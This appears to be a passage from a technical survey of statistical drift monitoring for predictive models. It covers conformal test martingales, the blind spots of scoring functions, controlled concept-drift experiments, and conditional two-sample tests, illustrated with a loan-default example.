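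When P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, a monitor without labels may raise an alarm, but the alarm comes from the change in the inputs and gives no information about whether the relationship has changed too. Tan and colleagues count this case among the kinds of drift that a monitor can detect without labels, which is true in the sense that an alarm may sound. In Solozobov's data, borrowers had changed so much since the 2008 reference year that all four monitors exceeded their thresholds from 2012 onwards, whether or not outcomes were reversed. Someone who saw only the data with reversed outcomes might have credited the monitors with detecting concept drift.

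Two explanations of a visible change can also fit the same unlabelled data. Suppose the lender screens out stray records, such as business loan applications that a software fault has sent to the consumer model, and the screen may reject at most 5% of genuine applications. One week, 10% of the records are strays, and all of them look like the most unusual 5% of genuine applications. That unusual region then holds 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5% of the records. The data would look the same if there were no strays and 14.5% of genuine applications fell in that region. If all the records were genuine, the screen could reject only 5/14.5, or about 34%, of those in the region. Because the data are the same in both cases, the same limit applies when strays are present, so the screen catches only about 34% of them.

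*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves the general version. If strays make up a share π of the records, no label-free rule that keeps false rejections within a limit α can guarantee catching more than α / (π + α(1 − π)) of the strays. A rule with access to the labels could catch them all. Any label-free method with a stronger guarantee therefore needs an assumption that rules out one of the two explanations.

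### Conformal test martingales

Once the outcome Y is available, a score can include it. Conformal test martingales can turn a stream of such scores into running evidence of a change. They test whether the records are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent records from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and a change in the distribution partway through generally breaks exchangeability.

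Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use the method to decide when a model needs retraining. The calculation begins with a score for each record. Their main choice is the residual with its sign,

α_n = y_n − ŷ_n.

The next step ranks the new score among all the scores so far, including itself. Its p-value is

p_n = [number of scores below α_n + θ_n × (number equal to α_n)] / n,

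where θ_n is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the 100th residual is the third highest so far, p is between 0.97 and 0.98. When the records are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores, and however good or bad the model.

An imaginary gambler then bets against uniform p-values, starting with a capital of 1. After each record, the capital becomes

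S_n = S_{n−1} × [1 + ε(p_n − ½)].

The gambler wins when p is high if ε = 1, wins when p is low if ε = −1, and makes no bet if ε = 0. If p is uniform, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the expected capital after the next bet equals the current capital. A process with this property is called a martingale. If the model starts to underestimate, p-values near 1 become common. With ε = 1, fourteen p-values of 0.9 in a row would multiply the capital by 111.

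Since nobody knows which way the residuals will move, Vovk and colleagues split the capital equally among the three values of ε. At each step, they pool 1% of the capital and divide it equally again. They call this strategy the Simple Jumper.

The alarm threshold comes from Ville's inequality. For a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative,

P(S_n ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c.

If the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 100, the probability of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. Repeating an ordinary test every day does not give this guarantee.

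The gambler bets on ranks because bets on the records themselves would have to be fair under every exchangeable distribution. A bet on the next applicant having high debts might be fair if 20% of applicants do, but favourable if 40% do. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves that, for sequences of two-valued records, a betting process that meets this condition can never increase, so it has no power to detect a change. Ranks avoid this problem because their distribution is the same whenever the records are exchangeable, but they contain only the information that the score preserves.

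Vovk and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of wines, with chemical measurements as inputs and quality ratings as outcomes. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on white wines and then gave it red ones. The capital grew to around 10⁷⁰, whereas it declined when they gave the model more white wines instead.

The decline can delay detection. If the capital has fallen to 0.01 when a change happens, it must grow 10,000-fold to reach the threshold of 100. A variant called CUSUM compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value, so old losses no longer delay the alarm. Ville's inequality does not apply to this ratio, so CUSUM guarantees only that the expected number of records before a false alarm is at least c, which is a much weaker guarantee for the same threshold.

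### A large shift that leaves the martingale flat

*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a change that no martingale based on a particular score can detect. Before the change, the input X and outcome Y are jointly normal, with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 1/2. Given an input x, Y then has mean x/2 and variance 3/4. The score is the true density of this conditional distribution, which is a natural choice for accurate prediction and depends only on the distance between y and x/2.

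In each of two simulations, Hallberg Szabadváry drew 10,000 records from this distribution and 10,000 more after moving the means of X and Y, with the covariance matrix unchanged. When the means moved to (2, 2), the Simple Jumper's capital ended above 10²⁵⁵. When they moved to (20, 10), the old and new records formed two separate clusters, but the p-values stayed uniform and the capital declined, as it does when nothing has changed.

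The reason is in the conditional mean. After a shift to (μ_X, μ_Y), the expected outcome for an input x is

μ_Y + ½(x − μ_X).

For (2, 2) this equals x/2 + 1, so outcomes are on average 1 higher than before for the same input. For (20, 10) it equals x/2, as before, and it stays x/2 for any shift along the line μ_Y = μ_X/2. In terms of the loan book, the smaller shift includes concept drift and the larger one is pure covariate shift. Solozobov cites the construction as a case where the inputs stay the same and the relationship changes, which is the wrong way round.

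After the larger shift, the true outcome's p-value is still uniform, which keeps the martingale flat and the predictions valid. A conformal prediction interval contains every candidate value of y whose p-value exceeds a chosen level. With a level of 5%, for instance, the interval still contains the true outcome 95% of the time. The intervals stay as narrow as before. An operator who wants to know only whether the relationship has changed would consider the absence of an alarm correct.

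Even if every individual forecast is right, the shift raises the average outcome from 0 to 10, which would matter to a lender that sets aside money for losses. The example assumes a score that uses the true relationship everywhere, including at inputs about twenty standard deviations above the earlier mean. A model fitted to the earlier records would probably be wrong there, and its residuals would change. A monitor of the inputs would detect the shift at once.

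### Detectable and hidden parts of a change

The Gaussian example is one case of the general principle. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, defines for each score A the class of all distributions that give it the same distribution as P does:

[P]_A = {Q : A(z) has the same distribution under Q as under P}.

If the records are independent, a change from P to any member of this class leaves the p-values independent and uniform, so no betting strategy has a positive expected gain. In one demonstration, Hallberg Szabadváry replaced images of handwritten digits with images of letters that had nearly the same distribution of scores, and the martingale behaved as if digits were still arriving.

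Most changes fall partly inside a score's blind spot. To measure how much of a change the score preserves, Hallberg Szabadváry uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the distribution before a change and T the one after it, D(P‖T) is the average, over records from P, of the logarithm of p(z)/t(z), the ratio of their probabilities. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It splits exactly into two parts:

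D(P‖T) = D(P_A‖T_A) + average over scores a of D(P_a‖T_a).

P_A and T_A are the distributions of the score, and P_a and T_a are the distributions of records with score a. The monitor can detect the first part but not the second, because it treats records with the same score as identical.

For example, suppose a model predicts the loss on each loan, and its errors, actual minus predicted in thousands of dollars, take four values:

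| Error | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Share after | 10% | 15% | 45% | 30% |
| Ratio, after / before | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The total divergence is 0.164. A monitor that scores only the size of the error detects a fall in the share of large errors from 50% to 40%, which looks like an improvement. This change contributes 0.020, or about 12% of the divergence. The monitor misses the other 0.144, which comes from the change in sign, since three quarters of the errors of each size are now positive instead of half.

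The hidden part is zero if the score is the likelihood ratio, A(z) = t(z)/p(z), shown in the last row of the table. Each record with ratio a is exactly a times as probable after the change as before it. The relative frequencies among these records therefore stay the same, and every D(P_a‖T_a) is zero. However, the operator must know T, the distribution after the change, to compute this score. A likelihood ratio designed for one change may also miss a different one that moves probability between records with equal ratios. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining several such scores, each designed for a change that would matter.

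These results assume a fixed score. If the monitor keeps refitting the score to new records, the set of changes it misses also varies over time, which may make a lasting blind spot less likely. Hallberg Szabadváry describes this as speculative.

### Blind spots in residuals and error rates

Scores that compare the outcome with the prediction are meant to detect changes in the relationship, but they also discard information. In the Gaussian examples, the conditional density does not depend on the sign of the residual. In a second Gaussian example, with a correlation of 0.8, Hallberg Szabadváry changes the inputs and the signs of the residuals but keeps the distribution of residual sizes fixed. In one version, the share of outcomes above the model's prediction rises from 50% to about 92%, and the martingale never raises an alarm. This change is concept drift, unlike the shift to (20, 10). An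 interval centred on the prediction would still contain the outcome as often as before, but the prediction would usually be too low.

The wine experiments show how much ignoring the sign delays detection when the change is only partly hidden. Vovk and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 white wines, used another 1,000 for calibration, and counted how many red wines arrived before the capital reached 100. The table gives the median count over 1,000 runs.

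| Model | Scoring the residual with its sign | Scoring its size only |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (a neural network) | 55 | 88 |
| Random forest | 70 | 222 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92 | 192 |
| Support vector regression | 156 | 720 |

With support vector regression and the size-only score, at least a quarter of the runs went through 1,000 red wines without an alarm. The fastest score was the distance from the new wine's measurements to the nearest training example, which raised an alarm after a median of 29 wines. That score does not use the quality ratings, so it would miss any change confined to P(Y|X).

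Keeping the residual's sign can make a change harder to detect, because a betting strategy can miss some changes in the p-values. In the slope flip from Y = 0.8X + ε to Y = −0.8X + ε, the residual y − 0.8x keeps a mean of zero while its variance rises from 0.36 to 2.92. Ranked against the old residuals, the new ones give p-values that cluster near 0 and 1 but still average 0.5. The Simple Jumper's average multiplier is therefore still 1, and its capital has no tendency to grow. If the score is the absolute value of the residual, the p-values average about 0.79 and the same strategy's capital grows quickly.

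*Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) addresses this by adding bets on the spread of the p-values. These replace p − ½ with 6p² − 6p + 1, which is positive near 0 and 1 and negative in the middle. In a similar wine experiment, the combined bets reduced the median delay from 165 records to 141 at a threshold of one million, but only from 86 to 83 at a threshold of 100. Betting on spread alone did much worse than the Simple Jumper when the data changed from red wines to white, because most of that change was in the mean.

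An error rate keeps even less information than a residual, because it scores each record only as right or wrong. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift* that a fixed model's error can change while the best possible model stays the same, and that the reverse can also happen. If the default rate in a group of borrowers rises from 10% to 40%, the best yes-or-no forecast for each member is still "will repay", so retraining would not change the forecast, even though it is now wrong four times as often.

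In an example of the reverse case, two groups of equal size have default rates of 40% and 60%. The model predicts repayment for the first group and default for the second, so it is wrong 40% of the time in each. The default rates then rise to 60% and 80%. The model is now wrong for 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, so its overall error rate is still 40%. A retrained model would predict default for both groups and be wrong only 30% of the time, but monitoring the overall error rate would not reveal this because the rate has not changed.

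## Controlled experiments with a changed relationship and unchanged inputs

In real records, the inputs and the relationship usually change together, but an experimenter who generates the data can change only the relationship. Three studies from 2026 did this. Their results mostly agree with the theory, but some of the figures depend as much on how the experimenters built the labels and set the thresholds as on the monitors.

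### Simulated streams with a fixed input distribution

Pullu and colleagues used 20 simulated streams that López Lobo published in 2020. The streams come from five families (SEA, SINE, STAGGER, MIXED and Random Tree). In each stream, the labelling rule changes three times while the input distribution P(X) stays fixed. In the usual versions of these generators, SEA labels a record by whether the sum of two inputs exceeds a threshold, and drift moves the threshold. SINE labels a point by which side of a curve it falls on, and drift swaps the two labels. STAGGER describes objects by size, shape and colour, and drift replaces one logical rule, such as "small and red", with another.

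In the main comparison, the first half of each stream was the reference sample and the second half was the current window. Within each family of streams, each test detected the change in either all the streams or none.

| Test | SEA | SINE | STAGGER | MIXED | Random Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four categorical tests, including chi-square and PSI, on single columns | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
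| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on each column, class label included | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Kernel and projection tests on the joint record | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row covers four tests. Two are versions of MMD, one exact and one with random Fourier features. The other two project the records onto random directions and compare the projections, one using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the other the Wasserstein distance.

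The zeros in the first row are expected, because those tests examine single input columns, whose distributions had not changed. The nonzero result for Random Tree is an artefact of its generator, which rescaled the class column at each change and so created a shift that a single-column test could detect.

Since the inputs were stationary, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov detections in SEA and STAGGER presumably came from the class column. Moving a threshold changes the share of records in each class, but swapping two equally common labels does not, which would explain the lack of detections in SINE and MIXED. Pullu and colleagues attribute this lack to the test's inability to detect dependence, together with a strict correction for testing many columns. If the artefact in Random Tree set off the categorical tests, they must have been applied to the class column there, and it is unclear why they detected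 nothing in SEA and STAGGER.

All the joint tests received the true class label as one of their columns, so their success does not show whether they would work for monitoring without outcomes. It also does not show how much of the signal came from the pairing of labels with inputs and how much from the labels alone. Pullu and colleagues point out that separating the two would require rerunning the tests with the inputs only, the label only and shuffled labels, which they did not do.

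The comparison also gives no false-alarm rates, because every stream contains drift. The missing rates matter most for the projected Wasserstein distance, which used a fixed cut-off of 0.05. In a separate check on unchanged image data, that cut-off gave false alarms in 50% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the sample size, so perfect recall from this monitor is weak evidence that it works. MMD with random features used a threshold from a permutation test, and its false-alarm rate in the same check was consistent with the intended 5%.

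A second analysis compared two adjacent windows of 5,000 records as they moved along each stream. The p-value of exact MMD fell below 0.05 around every change in SEA, MIXED and Random Tree and stayed high between changes. The projected Kolmogorov-Smirnov test partly succeeded in only two families, although it had found every change when comparing the two halves of a stream.

### A production table with an invented outcome

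Pullu and colleagues then moved to the Trendyol table, which feeds the retailer's recommendation system. It contained no usable outcome, since 148 of its 158 single-number columns, including those for clicks and shopping carts, held only zeros. The researchers therefore invented a label. The old rule gives a row the label 1 if a collection of products has any visual similarity to the product it was built around, which applies to 22% of rows. The new rule uses text similarity instead and gives the label 1 to 45% of rows. The two rules disagree on 57% of rows.

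The experiment left every input unchanged. It divided the table into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows and, starting 60% of the way through, moved some labels towards the new rule. The change was sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring, and each type had a strong and a weak form. Each test compared a bucket with a fixed reference sample, using ten input columns and the label.

| | Strong change | Weak change |
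|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped, averaged over the whole table | 5.2–10.3% | 0.29–0.57% |
| Labels flipped in a fully changed bucket | 26% | 1.4% |
| Share of rows with label 1, before → after full change | 22% → 32% | 22.0% → 22.5% |
| Random-feature MMD: changed buckets detected | 80.4% | 0% |
| Random-feature MMD: unchanged buckets flagged | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Projected Wasserstein: changed buckets detected | 82.7% | 13.7% |
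| Projected Wasserstein: unchanged buckets flagged | 10.2% | 9.7% |

The second and third rows follow from the experiment's design, and the detection figures are averages over the four kinds of drift. Under strong change, the MMD statistic also tracked the size of the change from bucket to bucket, with a correlation of 0.94.

The range of 0.29% to 0.57% understates the weak change because it includes the part of the table before the drift began. A fully changed bucket had 1.4% of its labels flipped, still 18 times fewer than under strong change. MMD² grows with the square of the flipped share, so the true MMD² was 324 times smaller.

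The strong change also raised the share of 1s among the labels from 22% to 32%. That is more than 70 standard errors for samples of this size, so counting the labels could have revealed it. The high detection rate therefore does not show that MMD detected a changed relationship. If the rows were independent, even the weak change would move the share of 1s by about four standard errors, although natural variation between buckets might hide a difference that small.

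The false-positive rate is estimated from very little data. MMD flagged one of 29 unchanged buckets in each scenario, or one of 38 for recurring drift. It was apparently the same bucket every time, number 25, whose collections were 19% larger than the reference and whose similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower. An alarm about this bucket correctly signals a change in the inputs. But the threshold was also calculated from those 29 unchanged buckets, including number 25, and is about 15 times the average statistic. Pullu and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is partly in-sample and that they have not yet recalibrated without the outlier.

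Bucket 25 also makes the weak result harder to interpret. In the weak condition, the correlation between the statistic and the size of the change was about −0.09. A spike at bucket 25 alone would produce a correlation of about −0.1, even if the statistic did not respond to the drift at all. The experiment therefore does not show whether MMD could detect a flip of 1.4% with a better threshold. The strong and weak conditions are also far apart, and each scenario was run only once. The best detection rate, 95%, is 20 of 21 buckets, with a confidence interval from 77% to 99%.

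The label's distribution had changed in this table, so column-by-column Kolmogorov-Smirnov could have detected the change from a single column. It failed because it raised an alarm for every bucket, changed or unchanged. The alarms came from two input columns that contained identifiers, one with about 5.9 million distinct values and the other with 183,000. The test compared the first 10,000 rows of a reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each bucket, and the identifiers in these two sets differed whether or not there was drift. The gap between the identifier distributions was about 0.20, more than three times the gap in the label column.

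Dropping the identifiers or sampling both sides the same way might solve this problem, but Pullu and colleagues tested neither. Exact MMD did almost as badly, flagging 98.4% of unchanged buckets. The researchers suspect that its bandwidth, which they re-estimated for each bucket from 3,000-row samples, varied too much. Both tests had a true-positive rate of 100%, so that rate alone would not have revealed the false positives.

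The invented label also makes the task easier because, before the drift, it was an exact function of one column in the record. Real outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults, vary a good deal among people with the same inputs, and that variation would make a change in the relationship harder to see.

### Weakening one cause in a simulated population

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* starts from a survey of mental health in technology workplaces. The outcome is whether a respondent has sought treatment, and the inputs are 22 other answers. The simulation fits a structural causal model, a set of equations that generates each variable from its direct causes plus random noise. An experimenter can then change one equation, keep the others fixed, and generate new respondents.

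The simulation altered the equation for treatment. Respondents who said their mental health interfered with their work were more likely to have sought treatment, and the simulation weakened this effect in 20 equal steps until it was half as strong. The scenario represents employees who still feel the interference but increasingly treat themselves. Because treatment does not influence any other variable in the model, the distribution of the inputs stayed the same.

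A classifier that had learned the old relationship kept predicting treatment for people who reported interference. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.69, with a low of 0.64 at step 12. A monitor based on principal components never raised an alarm, and its reconstruction error stayed between 0.200 and 0.211.

The single-column monitors were noisier. One used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions, with an alarm threshold of 0.1. The divergence never exceeded 0.018 for the interference answers or for treatment. But the largest divergence among the 22 inputs passed the threshold at 14 of the 21 points, including one where the effect was only 5% weaker. It did not pass the threshold at two later points, where the effect was more than 30% weaker. All 14 alarms were false, because the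 simulation had not changed the inputs. With 22 columns and only 500 records at each point, some column will often pass a fixed threshold by chance.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests gave a p-value of 0.05 or less for at least one input at 9 of the 21 points. Eight of these results came from the same column, age. Its p-value was below 0.23 at every point, including the first, which would be extremely unlikely if the tests were independent and the generated ages matched the reference sample. A fixed mismatch between the two, unrelated to the drift, is a more likely explanation than chance, which is the explanation *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* gives.

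The same test on the outcome column gave one p-value of 0.004, at step 12, although the paper's text describes these p-values as well above 0.05 throughout. The p-value was back to 1.0 at the next two steps, so an operator could not have used it to follow the change.

Outcome data revealed the problem. An alarm set to sound when precision fell by five percentage points went off when the effect was 15% weaker, and at every step from 25% onwards. The records contained the information, but none of the distribution monitors examined interference and treatment jointly. The experiment therefore gives no evidence against joint tests, and comparing the covariance between those two columns might well have detected the change.

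A changed relationship matters more when the model relies on it more. The simulation also weakened the effects of four other inputs that were among the most influential in the classifier's predictions, including family history and the availability of care. Even when these effects were reduced to half strength, none of the changes pushed precision below 0.7 for three steps in a row. For the interference answers, precision fell that far at an average weakening of 33% across 50 repeated simulations, with a 95% interval from 21% to 44%.

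### Which changes reach the inputs

Whether an input monitor can notice a change depends on where in the causal chain the change occurs. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, sort drift by this criterion and show when a changed outcome rule leaves P(X) alone. Suppose that the outcome does not cause any of the inputs. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

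P(x, y) = P(y | causes of y) × P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(x_d | causes of x_d).

We get P(x) by summing over the possible values of y. Only the first factor contains y, and it sums to 1, so P(x) is the product of the other factors. Changing the first factor therefore cannot affect P(x). If the outcome influences an input, y also appears in that input's factor and the argument fails. For example, a lender's records might include calls from debt collectors, which result from default. A change in who defaults would then also change who gets the calls.

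Barboza and colleagues tested five kinds of change on three causal graphs. Each simulated stream had 20,000 records, with a new change to the original rules every 2,000. They measured MMD between the original inputs and sliding windows of 200 records. To estimate changes in P(Y|X), they fitted a logistic regression to each window and computed the KL divergence between its predictions and those of a model fitted to the original data. They also tracked the accuracy of a decision tree that kept learning as labels arrived.

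| What changes | MMD of the inputs | Estimated change in P(Y given X) | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distribution of an input that has no causes in the graph | Rises | Rises | Low to moderate |
| The way one input affects another | Rises | Rises | Moderate to high |
| A common cause of an input and the outcome | Rises | Rises | Moderate |
| The outcome rule | No change | Rises | Moderate to high |
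| Which variables cause which | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Only changing the outcome rule consistently lowered accuracy without changing the inputs' MMD. Changing the causal links sometimes had the same effect. In some cases, the estimated change in P(Y|X) also stayed low while accuracy fell.

MMD rises in the first three rows, but the rise does not indicate how much harm the change does. As in the loan book, the inputs can shift while the model remains correct about each applicant. But a similar shift can accompany real errors if job insecurity, which the lender does not record, leads people to borrow more and default more often. When Barboza and colleagues changed an input's distribution and the outcome rule at the same time, MMD showed the same pattern as when they changed only the input's distribution, but accuracy fell further.

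The third column of the table does not isolate changes in the relationship either. It rises in the first row, where the rule that produces the outcome has not changed. A likely reason is that logistic regression draws a straight boundary between classes, whereas the simulated boundaries were irregular. The best straight approximation depends on where most of the inputs lie, so the fitted model changes when the inputs shift.

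One of the three graphs was an exception to the fourth row. In that graph, the outcome influenced some of the recorded inputs, and when the relationships were linear, a new outcome rule did not substantially reduce accuracy. Barboza and colleagues suggest that the decision tree was predicting the outcome from its consequences instead of its causes, much as a lender could identify defaulters from debt collectors' calls without knowing why they had defaulted. Consistent with this, accuracy dropped sharply when the experimenters stopped the outcome from influencing one of those inputs. As argued above, the new outcome rule could have changed P(X) in this graph, but Barboza and colleagues report no rise in MMD. Windows of 200 records may have been too small to show one.

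### When distances do track accuracy

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) reports a close relationship between statistical distance and lost accuracy, which looks like the opposite result. It measures distances between representations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally from a text. Raju injected random noise into 26 models that represent sentences, at 51 levels from zero to a standard deviation of 0.5, and measured at each level how far the representations had moved and how well a simple classifier could use them to tell positive from negative sentiment.

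His own measure, called Shesha, uses the distances between every pair of sentences. It ranks these distances with and without the noise and subtracts the correlation between the two rankings from 1. The average results across the 26 models include these:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Distance from the clean representations | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 2.8% |
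| 0.3 | 0.49 | 9.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 16.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 22.5% |

The rank correlation between distance and lost accuracy was 0.93 for Shesha and 0.94 for two established measures, CKA and Procrustes distance. For 15 text-generating models, the correlations were between 0.90 and 0.92.

These correlations are high largely because more noise increases both the distances and the loss of accuracy. Any measure that rises steadily with the noise, including the noise level itself, would have a similar rank correlation with lost accuracy. The experiment shows that the distances respond to this kind of damage, but it gives little reason to expect them to predict accuracy loss from other causes.

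A changed outcome rule is such a cause, because it leaves the model's representations where they were, whereas noise in the model causes wrong answers by moving them. If every true label reversed, a classifier that had been correct on about 90% of sentences would be correct on about 10%, and every distance in Raju's experiment would still be zero. Raju's results do not conflict with those from the simulated streams, which change the input-outcome relationship, because he used noise to change the input-output relationship and did not test a changed outcome rule.

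Even when the model itself has changed, distance is a poor measure of harm. Raju also compared 23 language models with versions that their developers had trained further to follow instructions. This training is meant to make the models more useful, yet the average Shesha distance was 0.25, higher than the 0.21 that accompanied a 2.8% loss of accuracy in the noise experiment. In another test, he made small changes to the weights of language models. When accuracy fell by less than 1%, Procrustes distance still raised an alarm in 44% of cases according to the text, or 39% according to a figure caption. For Shesha, the rate was about 7%.

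Conversely, small changes in the inputs can cause many errors. Pullu and colleagues tested image monitors on adversarial changes, which are slight pixel adjustments chosen to make a classifier fail. With samples of 1,000 colour photographs, exact MMD detected these changes in 7% of comparisons and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests in none. When the photographs were instead rotated, shifted or zoomed and some classes were missing, the same tests detected about 60% of the changes.

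*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* compares two changes that reduced a classifier's precision by nearly the same amount but affected its inputs differently. Weakening the link between interference and treatment by 25% reduced precision to 0.707. Shuffling half of the interference answers among the respondents, with the original link intact, reduced it to 0.701. Shuffling keeps each column's distribution the same but breaks the correlations between the interference answers and the other inputs, so a covariance-based monitor of the inputs could detect it. Weakening the link leaves those correlations unchanged.

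## Tests of the relationship when true outcomes are known

Once the lender knows how this year's loans turned out, it can compare this year's pairs of X and Y with last year's. A joint test, such as MMD on the complete records, can detect a change in which kinds of people default, but it will also raise an alarm if the same kinds of people default as before and more of them now apply. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* that two joint distributions can differ merely because their inputs do. A functional test has to distinguish a change in the relationship between X and Y from a change in the inputs.

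### Comparing outcomes at the same inputs

A conditional two-sample test checks whether P(Y|X) differs between two samples. It is easy to carry out on the loan book because X has only two values. If each sample contains 1,000 loans, about 200 of them belong to applicants with high debts. If the default rate for these applicants has risen from 12% to 22%, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors, and a change in the number of such applicants could not explain it. The overall default rate differs by only about 2 standard errors, and a change in the inputs alone could have raised it as much.

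With continuous inputs, there are no such groups to compare. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that when X is continuous, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate within 5% for every pair of continuous distributions with the same P(Y|X) has at most 5% power against any change, however large the change or the samples. Ordinary two-sample tests have no such limit, since a permutation test can control false alarms and still be powerful.

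A shift in the inputs can look like a change in P(Y|X) even when P(Y|X) is stable. Suppose that applicants default more often when their income, counted in pennies, is an odd number, and that nearly all of last year's applicants had even incomes while nearly all of this year's have odd ones. P(Y|X) is the same in both years, yet default appears to have become more common at every level of income. This example is implausible, but with a continuous input, a similar pattern could occur in any decimal place, too fine for a finite sample to reveal. A test that must allow for all such patterns can never reject the hypothesis that P(Y|X) is unchanged. Every usable test therefore adds an assumption, such as that similar applicants have similar default rates or that a fitted model is accurate.

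A second assumption is that the inputs overlap. Lee and colleagues require that any range of inputs possible in one sample also be possible in the other. If some of this year's applicants have debts larger than anyone had last year, last year's data contain no evidence of how such people would have behaved. When Hallberg Szabadváry shifted the means to (20, 10), the old and new records formed separate clusters, so comparing them could not have confirmed that the relationship was the same.

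### Conditional independence and membership probabilities

Many of these tests begin by pooling the samples and giving each record a label Z, which is 1 for the current window and 0 for the reference. The relationship is the same in both samples if and only if Y is independent of Z given X. In the loan example, this independence means that the year gives no information about whether the borrower will default beyond what is in the application. Any test of conditional independence can therefore be used to detect a changed relationship.

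One example, the generalized covariance measure, uses two fitted models. The first estimates f(x), the average outcome for input x in the pooled data. The second estimates g(x), the probability that a record with input x comes from the current window. For each record, the test multiplies the two residuals,

R = (Y − f(X)) (Z − g(X)),

then divides the sum of these products by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. In the loan book, suppose the share of applicants with high debts doubles and nothing else changes. With equal samples, g is 2/3 for applicants with high debts and 3/7 for the others. Within each group defaults are no more common in one year than in the other, so the products average zero. If instead the default rate for high debts rises from 12% to 22%, f is 17% for this group and g is 1/2. Their products then average 0.025, and the average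 over all applicants is 0.005.

The measure can also miss some changes. When the slope flips from Y = 0.8X + ε to Y = −0.8X + ε, f is zero everywhere and g is 1/2. The products for records with input x average −0.4x, so those for positive and negative x cancel. Multiplying each product by x before averaging would give −0.4 and reveal the flip, but an operator would have to choose that weighting in advance. The sign product needs the weighting X₁X₂ for the same reason.

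Independence tests usually assume that the number of records from each sample is random, whereas a monitor fixes it. Lee and colleagues also correct for this mismatch. They draw a random number of records from each sample, slightly fewer in total than are available, shuffle them together and run the test on those. With 1,000 records in each sample, and at most a 5% chance that the procedure needs more records than either sample contains, it keeps 1,819 of the 2,000. The generalized covariance measure can use all 2,000, because exchanging a few records hardly changes it, but Lee and colleagues give an example of a similar statistic for which using them all can produce the wrong false-alarm rate.

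The membership probability g also makes it possible to undo a shift in the inputs. If the samples are the same size, the ratio

r(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x)

is how common input x was in the reference relative to the current window. Giving each current record the weight r(x) makes the current inputs resemble the old ones. When the share of applicants with high debts has doubled from 20% to 40%, each of them gets a weight of 1/2 and everyone else a weight of 4/3. The weighted default rate is 4%, as before. If the default rate for high debts has also risen to 22%, the weighted rate is 6%, and only the changed relationship can account for the difference.

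After weighting, the operator can use almost any joint test. For MMD, with z and z′ from the reference and w and w′ from the current window, the distance becomes

E k(z, z′) + E r(w) r(w′) k(w, w′) − 2E r(w) k(z, w),

where r(w) is the weight for the inputs in w. Another option is to train a classifier to tell reference records from weighted current ones. If the relationship has not changed, its weighted accuracy is 50% on average, whatever classifier the operator chose. The best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV), with TV now the distance between the reference and the weighted current distribution.

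Errors in the weights can look like a changed relationship. Lee and colleagues therefore estimate r on one part of the data and run the test on another. In their experiments, they used 80% of the data for the weights and 20% for the test. Even then, a few records can dominate the test. A current applicant for whom g is 0.01 counts as 99 people, so one unusual default can decide the result.

The operator can also use g to resample the labels. An ordinary permutation test gives every record the same chance of being labeled "current", which is wrong if the inputs have shifted. Instead, the operator keeps each record's X and Y and redraws its label, choosing "current" with probability g(x). If the relationship has not changed and g is accurate, the redrawn labels are as plausible as the real ones. The p-value is the share of redraws with a statistic at least as large as the observed one.

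### Generated outcomes and similar applicants

Gao and colleagues avoid estimating these weights. They fit a generator, a model that produces random outcomes for any given input, to each sample. The test uses last year's generator to produce outcomes for this year's applicants and this year's generator to produce outcomes for last year's applicants, then compares each set with the actual outcomes. Because each comparison uses the same applicants on both sides, a change in P(X) alone does not create a difference. The statistic multiplies the two comparisons, so under the null hypothesis the generators' main errors cancel and the remaining error depends on the product of the two generators' errors. Each generator's error therefore only needs to shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the samples grow, instead of the usual n^(−1/2). The relationship test that still worked with 200 inputs when Jin and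 colleagues compared it with joint MMD also uses generative models.

A simpler idea is to compare each applicant with similar ones from the reference. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, rank a new record's score among those of old records, as conformal martingales do, but give more weight to old records with nearby inputs. If P(X) has changed but P(Y|X) has not, a test at the 5% level can give false alarms more than 5% of the time. This possible excess disappears as the neighbourhood shrinks, if the ratio of the new and old input densities varies smoothly. But smaller neighbourhoods contain fewer records. With ten independent, uniformly distributed inputs, a neighbourhood that covers half the range of each contains less than 0.1% of the sample.

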